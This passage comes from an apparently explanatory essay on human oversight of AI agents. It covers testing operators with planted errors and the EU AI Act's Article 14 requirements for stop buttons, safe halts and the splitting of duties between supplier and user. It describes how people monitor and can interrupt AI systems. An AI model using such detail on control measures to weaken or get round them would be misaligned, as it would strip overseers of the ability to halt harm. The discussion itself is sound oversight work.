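The planted errors help interpret a drop in the operator's rejections, which is ambiguous on its own. If the agents have improved, the operator should still catch the planted errors. Reid and colleagues suggest having reviewers judge the same cases twice, once with plenty of time and once under a normal workload. The difference shows how much the workload impairs their judgment. The company must ensure that a planted action can't run even if the operator approves it.

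Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work toward it. For example, an operator whose manager expects more rejections can easily reject a few harmless requests. Missed errors are a better reason for a break or a change of shift than for a mark against the operator.

### What Article 14 requires

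Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

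The article sets no response time, but it requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Oversight is hardly effective if the stop regularly comes after the harm, so the article arguably implies a time limit that depends on the system. Under that reading, 208 seconds might be acceptable for an agent that sorts job applications for a person to check the next day, but too slow for one that sends rejections immediately. Regulators don't have to accept that reading, but measured times from a drill would be useful evidence either way.

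Killing a process can leave the system in an unsafe state, such as with a database half updated. A system with irreversible steps may therefore need an orderly pause as well as an immediate stop.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the article assumes too much in expecting that people can follow what agents do in real time and can feasibly halt or reverse their actions. They add that someone must specify the triggers for emergency switches in advance. That is true of automatic switches, but an operator can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw. Their point about reversal is stronger, since some actions leave no safe state to return to.

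They also find a gap between the duties of the company that supplies a system and those of the company that uses it. The supplier must build in oversight measures or specify them for the user. The user must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise, but has no clear duty to set up the more complex measures that the supplier specifies. A supplier could therefore recommend a capacity reserve that the user never creates.

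Many agents fall outside Article 14 because it applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that fixes code would not usually count as high-risk.

The article doesn't apply yet. Amendments published on EUR-Lex in 2026 set the start at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
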